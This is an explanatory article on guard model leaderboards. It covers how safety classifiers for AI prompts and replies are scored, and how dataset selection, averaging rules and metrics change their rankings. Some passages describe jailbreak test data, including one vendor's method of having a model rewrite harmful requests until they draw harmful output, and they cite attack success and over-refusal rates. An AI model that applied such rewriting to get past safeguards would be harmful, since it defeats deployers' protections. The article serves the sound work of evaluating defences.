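# Guard Model Leaderboards: How the Choice of Datasets Shapes the Rankings

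## What a guard model leaderboard measures

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's reply, as safe or unsafe. Many papers call it a "guardrail model." The deployer, who runs the AI system, places the guard model alongside the main model that answers the user. Depending on the label, software then passes the text on, blocks it or sends it for a closer look. The deployer's written rules, called a policy, determine what counts as unsafe.

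Developers usually compare guard models by their average score on several public test sets. A leaderboard is a table of models sorted by this score.

### Where a guard model sits

A deployer can put a guard model before the main model, after it, or both. A guard on the input side stops attempted jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training) early, which saves the cost of running the main model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA. A guard on the output side catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests, but the deployer may have to hold back the reply until the check is done.

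Judging a prompt and judging a response are different tasks. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama Guard* that they were the first to separate them, reasoning that users mostly ask for information while AI systems provide it. Their model, built at Meta, takes a different instruction for each task and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with any violated categories on a second line. Current models also treat the tasks separately. NVIDIA's documentation for a small guard model, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), includes an example in which a user asks how to steal money from a place shown in a photograph and the main model declines. The guard model is expected to label the prompt "unsafe" and the response "safe". Leaderboards therefore often keep separate scores for prompts and responses.

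Larger operators may chain several classifiers. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that select content for a slower reasoning classifier to examine. The slower check sometimes runs alongside the conversation so the user does not have to wait.

### Why buyers and researchers want one number

Buyers need to compare guard models to choose one, and researchers need to show that a new model improves on the old ones, but each model has scores on a different handful of test sets. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) wrote in *GuardBench* that the lack of a standard benchmark made results hard to compare across publications. They built one at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre from 40 datasets, but Artificial Analysis still found no common standard.

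A single rank is also easier to advertise than a dozen separate scores. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that the company's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard.

### From test sets to a rank

Ranking guard models takes six steps: collecting datasets, reducing their labels to safe or unsafe, running each model on them, scoring it on each dataset, combining its scores, and sorting the models by the result.

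A leaderboard's component datasets are the test sets whose scores it combines. Their labels differ because their makers had different purposes and different ideas of harm. Bassani and Sanchez reduced all the labels to two, safe and unsafe, because the field has no generally accepted list of harm categories and some datasets have no categories at all. This required judgement about what to count as unsafe. One of their sources, a collection of prompts that OpenAI released for testing content moderation, has labels for eight kinds of harm, and they counted a prompt as unsafe if it had any of them. Another, ProsocialDialog, has conversations graded on five levels from "casual" to "needs intervention". They counted only the top two levels as unsafe, so a dialogue graded "probably needs caution" became safe. On several datasets with more than one annotator per item, they used the majority label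 and counted ties as safe.

After this step, every component dataset has an unsafe share, the fraction of its items labeled unsafe. This share varies widely in the GuardBench inventory. It is 7% for ToxicChat, a set of prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot demo, 44% for XSTest, which contrasts harmless questions that contain alarming words with unsafe ones, and 100% for SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 dangerous requests.

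Guard models produce output in different formats, such as a yes/no score or a short structured record, so the evaluator's software has to convert each output into one of the two labels. If a model outputs a probability, someone has to choose the threshold above which an item counts as flagged. Some models also need a policy along with the text. Artificial Analysis wrote one for each of these models and used it unchanged on all datasets.

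### Scoring one dataset

Suppose a component dataset holds 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe, and a guard model flags 125 prompts. This confusion table uses invented numbers to show how many of the model's decisions are right and how many are wrong.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
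| Safe prompts | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from it.

- Precision is the fraction of flagged items that really are unsafe: TP / (TP + FP) = 80/125 = 0.64.
- Recall is the fraction of unsafe items that the guard model flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the fraction of safe items that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45/900 = 0.05.
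- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that lies closer to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{160}{225} \approx 0.71$$

Recall or the false positive rate alone is easy to game. A guard model can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or a false positive rate of zero by flagging nothing. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, highlights low false positive rates only among models with a recall of at least 0.5. Much of F1's appeal is that it penalizes both extremes.

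A guard model's F1 on a leaderboard depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts as well as on the model, because the formula leaves out the 855 true negatives. If half of the 1,000 prompts were unsafe, and recall stayed at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.05, the model would flag 400 unsafe prompts and 25 safe ones. Precision would rise to 0.94 and F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.86, even though the classifier is no better.

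Inan and colleagues mainly used the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every possible threshold, whereas F1 uses only one. Bassani and Sanchez rejected that measure because they found it overstated precision at the expense of recall, and because it requires probabilities, which makes it inconvenient for comparing closed models. They reported F1 instead, or recall alone for datasets that contain only unsafe items.

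### Three ways of combining the scores

Say a leaderboard has $D$ component datasets. Dataset $d$ has $n_d$ items, and a guard model scores $F_d$ on it.

The equal-weight average is the plain mean of the dataset scores. Each dataset counts the same, whatever its size:

$$\text{Equal-weight average} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} F_d$$

The sample-weighted average multiplies each dataset's score by its number of items:

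$$\text{Sample-weighted average} = \frac{\sum_d n_d F_d}{\sum_d n_d}$$

The pooled score does without dataset scores. The evaluator merges all items into one big test set and computes F1 once:

$$\text{Pooled } F_1 = \frac{2\sum_d TP_d}{\sum_d \left(2\,TP_d + FP_d + FN_d\right)}$$

Pooling and sample-weighting give the same result for accuracy (the fraction of correct labels) but not for F1, though people often treat them as the same thing. The pooled F1 is a weighted mean of the $F_d$, in which each dataset's weight is the number of its unsafe items plus the number of its items that the guard model flagged. Large datasets usually dominate the pooled score, but a large dataset with few unsafe items may have little weight. Because the weights include the flagged items, they differ from one guard model to the next.

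In an invented example, guard models A and B are tested on two datasets. The large one has 5,000 prompts, 250 of them unsafe, and the small one has 500 prompts, 400 of them unsafe.

| | Large dataset | Small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | flags 175 unsafe and 75 safe prompts; F1 = 0.70 | flags 360 unsafe and 40 safe prompts; F1 = 0.90 |
| B | flags 200 unsafe and 50 safe prompts; F1 = 0.80 | flags 224 unsafe and 16 safe prompts; F1 = 0.70 |

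B is better on the large dataset and A on the small one. The totals come out as follows.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.800 | 0.750 | A |
| Sample-weighted average | 0.718 | 0.791 | B |
| Pooled score | 0.823 | 0.744 | A |

Under sample-weighting, the large dataset has ten times the weight of the small one, and B wins comfortably. Pooling puts A ahead again, because the large dataset contributes only 250 unsafe prompts, compared with 400 from the small one. If 2,500 of the 5,000 prompts were unsafe instead and all four F1 scores stayed the same, neither average would change, but the pooled score would become 0.728 for A and 0.789 for B, putting B ahead.

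All three rules are in use. Artificial Analysis takes the equal-weight average of three datasets with 5,083, 1,699 and 450 prompts, so that the largest, ToxicChat, does not dominate. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) weights by sample size because its datasets range from about 100 items to 3,000. Either choice is defensible, but equal weights make a single prompt in the 100-item SimpleSafetyTests count about 29 times as much as one in *GuardReasoner*'s 2,853-item version of ToxicChat (own calculation from the paper's table of dataset sizes), while sample weights give the largest dataset the most influence on the score. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels nine sources and merges them into one set of 32,460 items. The largest source supplies 28% of them and the smallest 2% (own calculation from the paper's table of sources).

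Other leaderboards combine these averaging rules or use different ones. The live GuardBench leaderboard merges more than 30,000 English prompts into one column, then averages that column with five others at equal weight. HiveTrace's GuardRate leaderboard uses harmonic and geometric means so that one bad result lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. The same term can also refer to different calculations. "Weighted F1" in *RealGuard* (2026) means an average over datasets weighted by sample count, but in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) it means an average over the safe and unsafe classes, weighted by the number of items in each.

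### How averaging became the custom

Early practice was more cautious. In 2023 Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard on each dataset separately and reported no average. They warned that comparison was difficult because each model and test set had its own list of harms. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added an "Avg." column for the equal-weight mean of F1 over five public prompt datasets, and a second for the mean over four response datasets. It reported its model's lead over GPT-4 on public prompts as the difference between their prompt averages.

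Later developers reused much of this setup. Liu and colleagues also used all five prompt datasets, and their abstract reports the new model's advantage over competitors in average F1. Qwen (2025), the team behind the Qwen3Guard models, wrote that its English tests "generally follow the settings of WildGuard" and put average F1 in the first figure of its report. The warning about differing lists of harms applies to these averages as much as to the separate scores, and arguably more, because an average doesn't show which list a model did badly on.

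### Where a choice can change the order

The combining rule comes late in the process, and by then the leaderboard's maker and the models' developers have already made several choices that can reorder the models:

- Which component datasets go in. Adding a dataset helps the models that happen to do well on it.
- Where the line between safe and unsafe falls. Had Bassani and Sanchez drawn it one level lower on ProsocialDialog, guard models that flag readily would have gained.
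- Which prompt, policy and threshold each guard model gets, and whether these stay fixed or vary from dataset to dataset.
- What the developer trained on. Training overlap means that the training data included the test items, near copies of them, or the training split of the same dataset.
- How old the datasets are. On a saturated test set most current models score near the maximum, so it hardly separates them.
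- Which measure applies to each dataset, above all where every item is unsafe and there are no safe items to flag wrongly.
- How to read the sorted list. HiveTrace publishes no confidence intervals and warns that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

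## How the main benchmarks choose their datasets

GuardBench uses written rules to select datasets. Most papers on new guard models have no such rules and reuse an earlier paper's list. Companies that sell guard models have also built their own benchmarks. These differences affect which kinds of harm count toward a model's rank and who chooses them.

### GuardBench's admission rules

Bassani and Sanchez started from a literature review and SafetyPrompts, an online catalogue of safety datasets, and considered more than 100 candidates. They kept 35, all in English. By their dataset table, 28 contain prompts and seven contain conversations in which the guard model judges the last utterance. To get in, a dataset had to

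- consist of chats with AI assistants, open-ended questions and instructions, or other text that fits into a prompt;
- have safety labels that match widely acknowledged harms, such as hate, weapons or self-harm;
- be public, on GitHub or Hugging Face, under a permissive license.

They excluded

- posts from social networks and forums, because people write differently there and the unsafe posts are mostly hate and discrimination;
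- multiple-choice and text-completion datasets, which do not convert easily into a test for guard models;
- datasets with labels from automated tools, such as OpenAI's moderation service or Google's toxicity scorer, the Perspective API;
- datasets that users would have to build from scratch or unlock with a password;
- jailbreak texts, because attacks were not their main interest. If a jailbreak dataset included the plain harmful request, they kept the request.

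Bassani and Sanchez then made five datasets. Four are machine translations of about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers rated around 100 translations per language, and the average rating was above four out of five. The fifth dataset, UnsafeQA, has 22,180 question-answer pairs. Bassani and Sanchez instructed an uncensored model to write both safe and unsafe answers to unsafe questions, and checked a sample by hand.

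The ban on machine labels does not guarantee that a person judged every item. In 12 of the 35 datasets, the label follows from how the maker built the set (own count from the paper's dataset table). For example, a maker who asks a language model for harmful instructions counts all of them as unsafe. Even without social media posts, datasets about hate or stereotypes supply 35% of the English prompts (own calculation from the same table).

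Leaving out jailbreaks can change how models rank. Rao and colleagues split their own test set, WildGuardTest, into plain prompts and jailbreaks. On the plain prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 85.6, ahead of 82.0 for Aegis-Guard Defensive, NVIDIA's stricter retrained version of the original Llama Guard. On the jailbreaks, Llama Guard 2 fell to 46.1, while Aegis-Guard Defensive fell to 74.5. A benchmark that followed GuardBench's rule would include only the plain prompts and so rank Llama Guard 2 higher.

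The Joint Research Centre has no guard model of its own in the ranking. Bassani and Sanchez did make one entry by prompting a general-purpose Mistral model with another guard model's policy, but they left it out of the main comparison.

### The list inherited from WildGuard

WildGuard comes mainly from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. Rao and colleagues tested it on ten public benchmarks:

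- for prompts, ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, AegisSafetyTest, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts;
- for responses, the HarmBench responses, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and XSTest-Resp;
- for detecting refusals, XSTest-Resp again.

They list these sets in their evaluation section but give no rules for choosing them. They built part of XSTest-Resp themselves, generating responses to the existing XSTest prompts and having people label the responses. They count the set as public because the prompts were already public.

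Rao and colleagues also thought the older datasets had too few jailbreaks and, above all, too few harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. Some covered a narrow range of harms, and some did not test for refusals or excessive caution. They built WildGuardTest to address these problems. It began as 1,725 synthetic prompt-response pairs, each labeled by three annotators. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. Rao and colleagues used the majority label, dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, and rechecked those where GPT-4 disagreed with the label.

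Liu and colleagues later used 13 benchmarks for GuardReasoner, the same ten plus WildGuardTest's three tasks. Qwen left out refusal detection but kept all nine prompt and response benchmarks. It added WildGuardTest and a newer NVIDIA dataset, Aegis 2.0, to both groups, and its own response set that includes AI models' written-out reasoning. Researchers still reuse these datasets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) trains three versions of a guard model on Aegis 2.0, WildGuard's data and ToxicChat.

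Using the same datasets lets readers compare scores across papers. WildGuard's six prompt scores are identical to the decimal in the tables of Rao, Liu and Qwen, which suggests that the later teams copied them. But papers that share datasets can still report different scores for the same model. Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4 scores 100 on the HarmBench prompts and 70.5 on OpenAI's moderation set, while Liu and colleagues report 78.7 and 81.4. The most likely cause is a different GPT-4 version or prompt.

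Outside this family of papers, the same dataset name can refer to different sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues' version of HarmBench has 239 prompts, while Bassani and Sanchez's has 320. Their versions of ToxicChat also differ in size.

A benchmark that reuses an earlier list of datasets also inherits its gaps and labeling mistakes. Of the six prompt sets in GuardReasoner's evaluation, Liu and colleagues mark only ToxicChat and WildGuardTest as containing adversarial prompts. Five papers showing that a model does well on this list are much weaker evidence than five separate tests, because most of the items are the same. Developers also know years in advance what the tests will contain.

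Some benchmarks have tried a different approach. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticizes existing benchmarks for their ad hoc harm categories. It argues that one category can have different implications in different domains, so it starts from written safety policies for many domains. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* keeps old texts but replaces their labels, using several language models and human adjudicators to apply one list of 15 categories. This addresses inconsistent labels more than narrow coverage, because five sources that also appear in Qwen's evaluation supply 84% of the items (own calculation from the paper's table of sources).

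### A benchmark filtered by kind of harm

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) makes nearly the opposite choices to GuardBench. Its authors work at the AI company Domyn, but none of the 14 models they ranked is Domyn's. They presented the study at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

The benchmark is meant to measure safety without mixing in security or privacy. It uses the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and defines eight kinds of safety harm within it: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. Its data come from four public datasets, from which examples outside those eight categories were removed.

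| Source | Items before | Items kept | Safe items kept | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 103 | 0 | copyright, cybercrime and other illegal activity, misinformation |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 154 | 0 | non-violent crime, illegal goods, disinformation |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 11,553 | 0 | terrorism, weapons, financial crime, privacy, politics, non-violent unethical behavior |
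| RealToxicityPrompts | 99,442 | 67,521 | 35,938 | flirtation |
| Total | 127,341 | 79,331 | 35,938 | |

A guard model that is good at catching requests for malware or weapons gets little or no credit for it here.

The bigger problem is that 85% of the remaining items (own calculation from the table above), including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether a language model continues them with something toxic. Bassani and Sanchez exclude it both because it is a completion dataset and because its labels are machine-made. Harsh and colleagues labelled an item unsafe if its Perspective API score for any of seven kinds of toxicity, averaged over the opening and its continuation, was above 0.5. So their ranking largely measures how well a guard model reproduces the output of Perspective, an older toxicity classifier.

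Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that taking all safe items from one source could bias the results, and explain that the other three datasets contain only harmful content by design. But one of the three, BeaverTails, also contains safe content, which makes up 45% of the items in GuardBench's version. Bassani and Sanchez also treat BeaverTails items as conversations, so the label applies to the AI's response, whereas Harsh and colleagues write that they evaluate only prompts. If the models saw only the questions, some of the "unsafe" labels describe responses the models were never shown.

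### Benchmarks with a vendor behind them

Artificial Analysis chose three datasets for its comparison with NVIDIA: WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. It describes them as current open datasets that together cover harmful prompts, harmful responses, refusals and excessive caution. However, they date from 2023 and 2024, and the comparison scored only prompts, so it did not use WildGuardTest's labels for responses and refusals.

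NVIDIA, the partner, has an obvious interest in the result because four of its models are in the comparison. One of them, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, was released on June 4, 2026, according to its listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, 2026). Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently, and it publishes its prompts for every model, so outsiders can at least check those. It would like future benchmarks to cover long conversations, the use of software tools, images and audio, and policies that the deployer supplies, none of which this one tests.

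White Circle, the company behind *CircleGuardBench*, has a stake in the rankings because it released the leaderboard together with two guard models of its own. It calls these models state of the art and says they beat ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key measures.

White Circle also wrote the test, using 17 harm categories drawn from those of OpenAI's and Google's moderation services. It added real harmful queries from a public chat collection and HarmBench. It made jailbreaks by having a language model rewrite each harmful request in many ways, using other models to filter out weak versions, and keeping the versions that got harmful output from a target model. Three language models then judged the responses, and White Circle removed those on which they disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also removes the borderline cases on which guard models differ most.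 GuardBench would have excluded this material both for its jailbreaks and for its reliance on machine judgment.

One of the 17 categories is creative writing that revolves around crime or "unethical behavior". Under the policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, fiction is safe unless it seeks to enable harm. A guard model that passes a request for a heist story could therefore be marked right on one leaderboard and wrong on the other. A company that trains its models on its own categories and then tests every model on them has an advantage even if it runs the test honestly.

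Guardrails AI also ranks first on its own leaderboard. Its *AI Guardrails Index* gives the company's content moderation product the highest F1, 0.718, compared with 0.596 for Google and 0.512 for Microsoft, and concludes that the product is clearly the most effective.

Developers who test their own guard models have the same conflict of interest in a milder form. WildGuard, GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard each have the highest average score on prompts in their developers' own tables. Reusing an existing list of datasets offers some protection, since the developers of GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard did not pick most of the datasets to suit their models. WildGuard's developers had less of this protection because they drew up the list and created some of the data.

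IBM's Granite Guardian models took the lead on GuardBench, which IBM Research could fairly call independent. Inkit Padhi, who worked on the models, said they had done well on benchmarks the team had not tried before. But IBM's announcement describes GuardBench as a measure of how well guard models detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreak attempts. Bassani and Sanchez, who built GuardBench, excluded jailbreak texts and included no hallucination dataset.

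The claim of "six of the top 10" in the same announcement depends partly on how many models IBM entered. Six of the 15 models on the live board are Granite Guardian models of different sizes and versions. All six are in the top eight, which is a strong result, but a company that entered one equally good model could have claimed only one place.

The live board lacks newer models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. *TRACE* (August 2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that reason at length, is more current. It evaluates 18 guard models, including Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and Alibaba's newer YuFeng-XGuard.

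### The same models on several boards

The next table ranks five well-known families of guard models on four boards. The ranks from Harsh and colleagues are as published. The others were calculated for this comparison from the average columns of the live GuardBench leaderboard and the prompt tables in the GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard papers. Model versions are in brackets, and a dash marks an absent family.

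| | GuardBench, live board | Liu and colleagues | Qwen | Harsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models ranked | 15 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Test data | prompts in five languages, English responses | six English prompt sets | seven English prompt sets | one merged English set |
| Score | equal-weight F1 | sample-weighted F1 | equal-weight F1 | recall |
| Granite Guardian | 1 (3.1 8B) | – | – | 5 (3.3 8B) |
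| Qwen3Guard | – | – | 1 (8B), 2 (4B) | 1 (4B) |
| WildGuard | – | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama Guard | 9 (3 8B) | 14 (3 8B) | 7 (3 8B), 8 (4 12B) | 12 (4 12B) |
| ShieldGemma | 13 (2B), 14 (9B) | 13 (9B), 20 (2B) | 9 (9B) | 11 (2B) |

Raw ranks are hard to compare across benchmarks because the benchmarks rank different sets of models. The 20 models ranked by Liu and colleagues, for example, include general-purpose ones such as GPT-4. Comparing the order of two models is more useful, and some pairs keep the same order across benchmarks. WildGuard and the Granite Guardian models in the table rank above the listed versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma wherever they appear together.

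The order of Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B depends on the leaderboard. Llama Guard leads by seven points on GuardBench and by nine in Qwen's table, but trails by 0.3 points in the GuardReasoner table by Liu and colleagues. The last two leaderboards share six prompt sets, so weighting explains more of the difference between them than the choice of datasets does. When Qwen's scores on those six sets are weighted by GuardReasoner's item counts, Llama Guard's lead shrinks from 9.9 points to 0.2 (own calculation from Qwen's English prompt table and the GuardReasoner table of benchmark sizes).

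ShieldGemma 2B ranks above Llama Guard 4 on the board of Harsh and colleagues, probably in part because of the datasets. Llama Guard 4 catches 92% of the unsafe items from HarmBench and ShieldGemma catches 82%. On RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies 73% of all unsafe items (own calculation from the composition table), Llama Guard 4 catches 22% and ShieldGemma 38%. Differences between the models' policies may explain this. According to *TRACE*, ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, which is close to what Harsh and colleagues kept after filtering. Llama Guard's longer list includes many of the harms they removed but has no category for profanity, according to White Circle's comparison of policies. ShieldGemma also leads on F1, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the ranking. However, Liu and Qwen compared different versions of both models,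 which complicates comparison with their results.

The clearest evidence that datasets affect rankings comes from within a single leaderboard, where the metric and settings stay fixed. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, ranks third of 14 models by recall on RealToxicityPrompts but thirteenth on BeaverTails (our ranking, based on the table of recall by dataset in Harsh and colleagues). Harsh and colleagues write that model rankings are consistent across sources. This is true of first place and most of the bottom places, but not of EthicalEye.

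MD-Judge, an academic guard model, shows the same thing on GuardBench. It ranks second on English responses and sixth on English prompts but eleventh overall, because four of the six columns are translations of the prompts, and it does badly on those translations. On the two English columns alone, it would rank fifth (own calculation from the live leaderboard). IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B would still be first, so its top place does not depend on the translations.

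Other disagreements come from the metric or the settings. For example, Qwen3Guard ranks first by recall in the study by Harsh and colleagues, but it would rank second by F1, behind an NVIDIA model. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial". If Harsh and colleagues had counted that label as safe, the model's recall would have dropped from 84% to 47% and its rank to tenth.

ShieldGemma 2B is the most extreme case. It averages 71 on GuardBench, slightly more than the 9B version, but only 9 in Liu and colleagues' table, where the 9B version scores 69. On SimpleSafetyTests, where every prompt is dangerous, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 5.8 for the 2B model. A working guard model should not miss nearly all of these prompts, so the prompt template or the threshold is a much more likely cause of the low scores than the choice of datasets.

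## Test sets with few or no safe examples

Many public test sets contain only unsafe items, so a guard model cannot make a false positive on them. A model that flags every prompt would get a perfect score on these sets, even though it would be useless to a deployer because it blocks every user. In GuardBench, 19 of the 28 English prompt sets contain only unsafe prompts (own count from the paper's table of datasets). Bassani and Sanchez point out that many of the datasets they collected were not made for evaluating guard models.

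A test set with no safe examples cannot produce false positives, so precision is 1 as soon as the model flags anything, and only recall can vary. GuardBench therefore reports recall on these sets. Rao and colleagues, like Qwen, report F1 on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, the two unsafe-only prompt sets they use. With precision fixed at 1, F1 depends only on recall. It equals 2r/(1+r) for recall r, so a recall of 0.50 becomes an F1 of 0.67. Lowering the model's threshold for flagging can raise either score but never reduce it. On a mixed set, a lower threshold also produces false positives, and how much they reduce F1 depends on the share of unsafe examples.

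### The score for flagging everything

A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the unsafe share p, because that is the fraction of flagged items that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A guard model that flags every example as unsafe gets an F1 of 0.13 on a test set where 7% of the examples are unsafe, 0.67 where 50% are, and 1 where all of them are. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore a strong result on the first set but hardly better than flagging everything on the second.

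Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about the items maximizes its expected F1 by flagging all of them. Suppose a test set has n items, of which a are unsafe, and let p = a/n. If the classifier flags c items at random, cp of them are unsafe on average. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, always equals a + c, so the expected F1 is 2cp/(a + c). This rises with every additional flag and reaches 2p/(1 + p) when the classifier flags all n items.

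Lipton and colleagues also found that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach on that set. A guard model that can reach 0.80 should flag anything with at least a 40% chance of being unsafe. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 50%. Developers who tune for F1 therefore have a reason to flag some items that are probably safe, even on mixed sets.

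### GuardBench with and without the unsafe-only sets

The next table compares flagging everything with the two models that Bassani and Sanchez found best on prompts. Llama Guard Defensive is the model that Rao and colleagues call Aegis-Guard Defensive. The nine datasets are GuardBench's mixed English prompt sets. The F1 scores for flagging everything are calculated here from the unsafe shares in the GuardBench paper's table of datasets, and the other F1 scores are as published.

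| Dataset | Unsafe share | Flag everything | Llama Guard Defensive | MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 7% | 0.131 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| SafeText | 25% | 0.400 | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 31% | 0.473 | 0.658 | 0.774 |
| ToxiGen | 43% | 0.601 | 0.760 | 0.821 |
| XSTest | 44.4% | 0.615 | 0.783 | 0.858 |
| I-Physical-Safety | 50% | 0.667 | 0.526 | 0.243 |
| Hatemoji Check | 52% | 0.684 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
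| DynaHate | 55% | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.788 |
| HateCheck | 69% | 0.817 | 0.877 | 0.921 |

On eight of the nine test sets, both guard models score higher than a model that flags every example would. On the ninth, I-Physical-Safety, such a model would score 0.667, and all 13 entries in the paper score lower.

Adding the 19 unsafe-only sets changes the result. The averages below weight each dataset equally and use recall on the unsafe-only sets and F1 on the others, as GuardBench does (own calculation from the paper's table of datasets and its main results table).

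| | All 28 sets | 19 unsafe-only sets | Nine mixed sets | Mixed sets without ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.861 | 1.000 | 0.566 | 0.621 |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0.835 | 0.899 | 0.701 | 0.716 |
| MD-Judge | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.712 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.771 | 0.802 | 0.704 | 0.739 |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 0.768 | 0.804 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Llama Guard | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.645 | 0.656 |

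Across all 28 test sets, labeling every example unsafe scores higher than every model Bassani and Sanchez tested. Llama Guard Defensive ranks first among the models because of the 19 sets that contain only unsafe examples. It has higher recall than MD-Judge on 17 of those sets, while MD-Judge has higher F1 on six of the nine sets that also contain safe examples.

MD-Judge's lead on the mixed sets depends on ToxicChat, though. Its advantage is largest on that set, and its developers trained it on ToxicChat's training split. With ToxicChat excluded from the comparison, Llama Guard 2 comes first and MD-Judge falls just behind Llama Guard Defensive. The unsafe-only sets clearly help Llama Guard Defensive, but the mixed sets do not show which model is best.

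Whether flagging everything wins also depends on the measure. If GuardBench used F1 on the unsafe-only sets too, Llama Guard Defensive would average 0.863, almost the same as the 0.861 for flagging everything (own calculation from the same tables). That is still a poor result for a model meant to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Bassani and Sanchez did not publish this average. They compared the models dataset by dataset and concluded that there was no clear winner on prompts. They also published scores on merged sets, where it is harder to score well by flagging everything. The merged English set is 61% unsafe, so doing so gets 0.758, well below MD-Judge's 0.861 and Llama Guard Defensive's 0.850. But on the German, French and Italian translations, which have the same unsafe share, flagging everything would beat MD-Judge, the original Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 (own calculation from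 the same tables).

Some of Llama Guard Defensive's lead reflects a real ability to catch attacks. Rao and colleagues put several guard models around a chat model, Tulu 2, and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all written in the style of jailbreaks. Without a guard model, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded and Tulu 2 refused none of the harmless prompts. With Llama Guard Defensive, only 12.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 25.7% for MD-Judge, but 16.0% of the harmless prompts were refused, compared with 4.4% for MD-Judge. A test set with only unsafe examples would miss these refusals. With WildGuard, 2.4% of attacks succeeded and 0.4% of harmless prompts were refused, so stopping attacks did not require refusing as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard Defensive did.

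The average that Rao and colleagues introduced is less exposed to this problem. Although two of its five prompt sets contain only unsafe prompts, two of the other three contain mostly safe ones. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) counts 362 unsafe prompts among the 2,853 in ToxicChat's test split and 522 among the 1,680 in OpenAI's moderation set. AegisSafetyTest has 233 among 359, according to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). A model that flagged every prompt would therefore average 69.7 out of 100 (own calculation from these counts). In Rao and colleagues' table of public benchmarks, only OpenAI's moderation service scores lower, at 41.8. The original Llama Guard scores 74.4 and WildGuard 86.1.

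Even here, flagging everything scores 69.7, which leaves much of the scale unused. WildGuard's reported score of 86.1 is 16.4 points above that baseline.

### Whether XSTest restores the balance

Bassani and Sanchez write that unsafe-only sets have only "negative predictive power" and should be used to find weaknesses, not to establish general strengths. A guard model that misses half of the dangerous requests in such a set has a problem, but catching them all doesn't show that a model is good, because it may just flag everything.

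The term comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which uses it more broadly. A contrast set consists of slightly altered test items, and errors on it prove that a model's decision boundary is wrong. Success doesn't prove that the boundary is right, because no set can include every possible alteration. The paper notes that ordinary test sets have the same limit. The limit is much more severe for unsafe-only sets, since a classifier can pass them by labeling every input unsafe regardless of its content.

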